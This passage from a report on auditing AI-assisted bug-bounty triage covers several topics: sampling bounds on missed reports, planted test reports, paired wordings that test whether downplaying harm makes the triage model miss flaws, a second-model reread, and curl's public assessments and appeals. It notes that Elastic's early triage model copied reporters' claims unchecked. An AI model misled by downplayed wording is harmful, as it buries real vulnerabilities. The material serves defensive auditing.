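When a sample contains no misses, dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate. Here the bound is about 1 percent, or up to 50 missed reports among the 5,000.

If the person finds two misses, the best estimate is 2 in 300, or about 33 missed reports in all. The upper bound is now the value of *p* at which a sample would contain two misses or fewer only 5 percent of the time:

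(1 − *p*)^300 + 300*p*(1 − *p*)^299 + 44,850*p*²(1 − *p*)^298 = 0.05.

This gives about 2.1 percent, or a little over 100 missed reports.

Even if at most 1 percent of the closed reports are real, the system can miss a much larger share of all real reports. Suppose people confirmed 150 vulnerabilities among the reports the system passed, and it closed another 50 real reports. It then missed 50 of 200, or a quarter.

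The calculation also assumes that the second review is always right. If the reviewer recognizes only 80 percent of real flaws, the bound after a clean sample rises from 50 missed reports to about 62. Hiding the first verdict should help, and so should mixing in some accepted reports, so that the reviewer can't assume every report is invalid. The reviewer should also apply the rules that were in force when the team closed the report, because projects such as curl have raised their threshold for accepting minor flaws.

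A sample with no misses can still hide poor performance on one category of flaw, as Elastic found when it tuned its system. If cross-site scripting makes up 5 percent of closed reports, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 such reports. Finding no misses among those 15 gives an upper bound of 18 percent on the miss rate for that category.

An audit sample has to cover every stage that can close a report. Auditing only Elastic's own rejections, for example, would miss the reports that HackerOne's AI had already filtered out.

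At Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes per report, rechecking 300 reports would take 150 to 300 hours. A small project can spread this work over time. The three-maintainer library described earlier puts about 12 reports a week in its slow queue. If it closes them all, rechecks two a week and finds no misses in a year, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3 percent, or about 18 of the year's 624 closures.

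### Looking harder where a miss would cost most

Random samples are a poor defence against someone who buries one particular report. A sample of 300 from 5,000 has a 6 percent chance of including it, and the team would have to recheck 4,750 reports to raise that chance to 95 percent. The upper bound limits the average error, but an attacker can succeed by burying a single report, which hardly changes that average.

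A team can improve its chances of catching a serious miss by sampling more heavily where a miss would do the most damage. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 closed reports concern code that checks passwords or handles data from the network. The table compares two ways of choosing 300 reports, assuming neither sample contains a miss.

| Method and group | Rechecked | Chance of including one particular report | Upper bound on missed reports |
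|---|---|---|---|
| Even sampling, 400 sensitive reports | 24 | 6% | 45 |
| Even sampling, 4,600 others | 276 | 6% | 48 |
| Weighted sampling, 400 sensitive reports | 200 | 50% | 4 |
| Weighted sampling, 4,600 others | 100 | 2% | 134 |

Weighted sampling gives a much tighter bound for sensitive code but a looser one elsewhere. The team also has to weight any misses it finds. Each miss among the 200 sensitive reports sampled counts as two in that group, and each miss among the 100 others counts as 46.

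The groups should be based on the code involved, not the severity stated in the report, because someone trying to bury a flaw would describe it as harmless. An attacker could still name the wrong file, so the team needs to check the second group too.

### Planting reports with known answers

A team can also plant test reports of real flaws in its own queue and see whether triage passes them. Unlike an audit sample, this directly measures the share of real reports that triage misses. If triage passes all 60 planted reports, the upper bound on that share is about 5 percent, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

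Good test reports are hard to make. If a report describes an old, published flaw, the model may recognize it from an advisory in its training data. It is better to use confirmed but unpublished flaws, or to add a flaw to a private copy of the code and have triage assess the report against that copy. The reports should also vary in quality, because a set of clear reports from experts won't show how triage treats a beginner with weak English.

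The team can use pairs of reports to test for manipulation. Suppose it describes 40 flaws twice, once plainly and once in a way that plays down the harm, and sends the two versions through triage separately. If 38 of the plain versions pass but only 29 of the others do, the wording alone caused triage to miss nine more flaws.

One person should keep the list of planted reports and withdraw each one before anybody writes a patch or an advisory for it. Only the team should plant them, because an outsider who did so would be adding to the flood.

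### Flaws that others find later

When someone finds a new vulnerability, a team can check its old decisions by searching its closed reports for the same root cause. A match usually means that triage missed the flaw, because the team would probably have fixed it if it had accepted the report. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, writes that engineers at Aisle, a security company, spent about a year examining curl with AI tools, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. The curl team can run this search for each one, and so can outsiders, because curl publishes all reports, valid or not, once it has handled them.

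These matches give a minimum number of missed reports but not a rate. If an outside audit found a fifth of the flaws still in the code, two matches would suggest about ten missed reports in all, but nobody knows what fraction an audit finds.

If a team wrongly closes a report, someone else may soon report the same flaw. The duplicate gives the team another chance to catch the mistake, but only if it doesn't copy the old verdict.

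### A second reading by a different model

Having a second model reread every closed report is affordable. At Elastic's price of $0.50 to $1.15 per analysis, 5,000 reports would cost $2,500 to $5,750, while engineers would need at least 2,500 hours to reread them. If the second model flags 250 reports as plausible, people can review those in 125 to 250 hours. The second model should be given the original report but not the first model's analysis. Elastic found that early versions of its system adopted a report's language without checking it in over 30 percent of analyses, and a second model could adopt the first one's language in the same way.

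Comparing the findings of two independent readers also gives an estimate of how many real flaws both missed. Suppose each reads all incoming reports, and people check every report that either one accepts. Reader A finds 120 real flaws, reader B finds 110, and 100 of these flaws are found by both. Reader A has found 100 of reader B's 110, or 91 percent. If it found the same share of all real flaws, the total is 120 × 110 / 100 = 132. Together the readers found 130, so they missed about two.

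That estimate is too low if the models miss the same flaws, as they often do. A flaw that both models classify as harmless never enters the calculation. So the team should still take a random sample of the reports both models rejected.

### What programmes publish instead

No programme appears to publish a measured rate of missed reports. The nearest substitutes are Elastic's agreement figure and the reopened cases that Nitu tracks at Splunk, though he gives no totals for these cases.

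*56% Faster Validation*, by Pearson and Russchen, reports that HackerOne's customers accept 94 percent of its AI system's recommendations. This figure would include any wrong closures that busy reviewers approved. The system also learns from those decisions, so approving a mistake could make the system more likely to repeat it.

The bounty platform YesWeHack advertises its triage service under the title *100% decision-ready reports. Zero false positives*. A service could make both claims true by rejecting every doubtful report, and few customers would know which valid reports it had rejected. A programme could fix this by publishing how many reports it closed, how many of those it rechecked, how it chose which ones to recheck, and how many it found it had wrongly closed.

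### curl's public assessments

Since late October, curl has let anyone watch and challenge its decisions on flaws below high severity. Stenberg explained the labels on 3 November.

| Label | Meaning | What the maintainers do |
|---|---|---|
| vuln:ASSESS | Someone claims or suspects a vulnerability | Decide whether it is one, with comments from anyone |
| vuln:NONE | No vulnerability, or a risk too small to rate as low | Treat it as an ordinary bug |
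| vuln:LOW or vuln:MEDIUM | A confirmed vulnerability | Merge a fix as soon as it works, and prepare a CVE record and an advisory |

The maintainers will reassess a verdict, whether it is a severity level or "NONE", if someone objects with "a reasonable and convincing argument".

Openness attracts people who know how other software uses curl, and it lets operating-system makers pick up fixes earlier. But attackers can also read the public pages, including curl's draft advisories. The CVE database receives the details only on release day, perhaps several weeks after a draft appears. Until then, an attacker who follows the project may know about a flaw that most security tools don't yet detect.

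The added danger is smaller than it seems because curl already put patches for minor flaws in its public code without mentioning security. Attackers had to work out which changes mattered, and now they can learn this from the labels. For minor flaws, having more reviewers seems worth the added danger.

If the curl team mistakes a serious, privately reported flaw for a minor one, it closes the report on HackerOne and publishes it. Other people may notice the mistake, but attackers may notice it first. A second maintainer should therefore check any downgrade before the report becomes public.

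Stenberg reported that by 14 November curl had received more than 50 reports under the new policy, and that 18 confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release, with draft advisories open to comment. Neither that update nor his later post on Anthropic's scanner gives the number of objections or the number of verdicts they changed. The 40 scanner findings that the team judged not to be vulnerabilities would be a good first set to audit, because anyone can read the reports and the team had just tightened its criteria.

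### Who decides an appeal

curl is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that decides which flaws in its own software get a CVE identifier. A reporter who disagrees can go to MITRE. The certificate dispute described earlier was curl's first since it became a CNA, and Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) gives the timetable. The appeal arrived on 10 February. MITRE asked curl for its reasons then, again in late May and again in mid-June, and curl sent nearly the same answer each time. MITRE upheld the decision on 24 June, after 134 days.

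curl resists such appeals partly because each CVE sets off work for security teams all over the world, on software with around thirty billion installations. An appeal that wrongly succeeds therefore has a cost as well.

A dispute over a vulnerability report to Microsoft ended without an independent decision. Justin O'Leary reported that a user with limited backup rights could take full control of a cluster of machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft rejected the report on 13 April 2026, arguing that the attacker would already need administrator access, which O'Leary disputed (Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability*). CERT/CC independently confirmed the flaw three days later, but then closed the case because Microsoft is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products (*Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report,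 no CVE issued*). Microsoft said it had made no changes to the product.

Vendors don't always prevail. In another case, which the CVE Board discussed, a second CNA disputed a vendor's decision on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the CVE record itself.

### An appeal procedure that limits the load

AI tools make appeals as easy to write as reports, so a project needs a way to reject empty ones quickly. The CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* has a fixed series of levels and a final decision that nobody can appeal. A single project could use a shorter version:

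1. The closing message gives a specific reason and explains how to appeal. It goes to every reporter; Microsoft promises one only to those who have opted in to automatic messages.
2. Each report gets one appeal, which must contain new evidence or identify an error in the stated reason. For example, the reporter might show that a page open to any visitor calls a function the team thought only administrators could use.
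3. If the evidence is a reproducer, the isolated test machine runs it before a maintainer spends any time on the appeal.
4. Someone who did not make the first decision reads the original report, then the appeal, and only then the earlier verdict.
5. That person answers within a set time, such as 14 days, and the decision is final unless someone later produces a new test result.

Suppose three of the small library's 12 weekly closures lead to appeals, and two of those contain nothing new. The maintainers then have one appeal a week to consider, which might take half an hour. A mass sender can still appeal every closed report, but has to find something new for each. They also can't appeal the same one repeatedly.

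A project with one maintainer could ask a trusted person from another project to hear appeals. If an appeal could involve a flaw that is still secret, the two should agree on this arrangement in advance.

Successful appeals reveal reports that were closed by mistake, but their number is a poor estimate of all such mistakes. Confident reporters with time to spare are more likely to appeal, while a beginner may accept a wrong decision. If 10 of 100 appeals succeed, the team knows of 10 mistakes. To estimate how many more there are, it still needs to check a random sample of the closures that nobody appealed.

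### Signs that triage is failing

None of these signs proves that a team is missing reports, but each is a reason to recheck some closures.

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| A newly confirmed flaw matches a closed report | Triage missed it, or the first report left out what made it dangerous |
| More appeals succeed | The filter has become too strict, or the closing messages have made it easier to appeal |
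| The share of passed reports that are real rises while closures also rise | The filter has improved, or it now rejects every doubtful report |
| Reviewers almost never overrule the model | The model is very good, or the reviewers have stopped checking |
| Triage closes every report about one component | The reports are junk, the rules have a blind spot, or someone is flooding that component |
| Reporters with good records stop writing | They have lost trust in the team, or they have found better-paid work |
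| Reporters publish flaws that have no fix | The team rejected or ignored them, or the two sides have fallen out |

The last sign can be particularly hard to interpret. In 2026 a researcher known as Chaotic Eclipse published unfixed flaws in Microsoft's products after a dispute with the company's security response centre. The researcher said Microsoft had closed their account for reporting flaws. Microsoft told CPO Magazine that it does not remove such accounts and could not confirm which one the researcher meant. An outsider can't tell from this whether triage failed, but Microsoft could check by having a new reviewer reread the researcher's closed reports.
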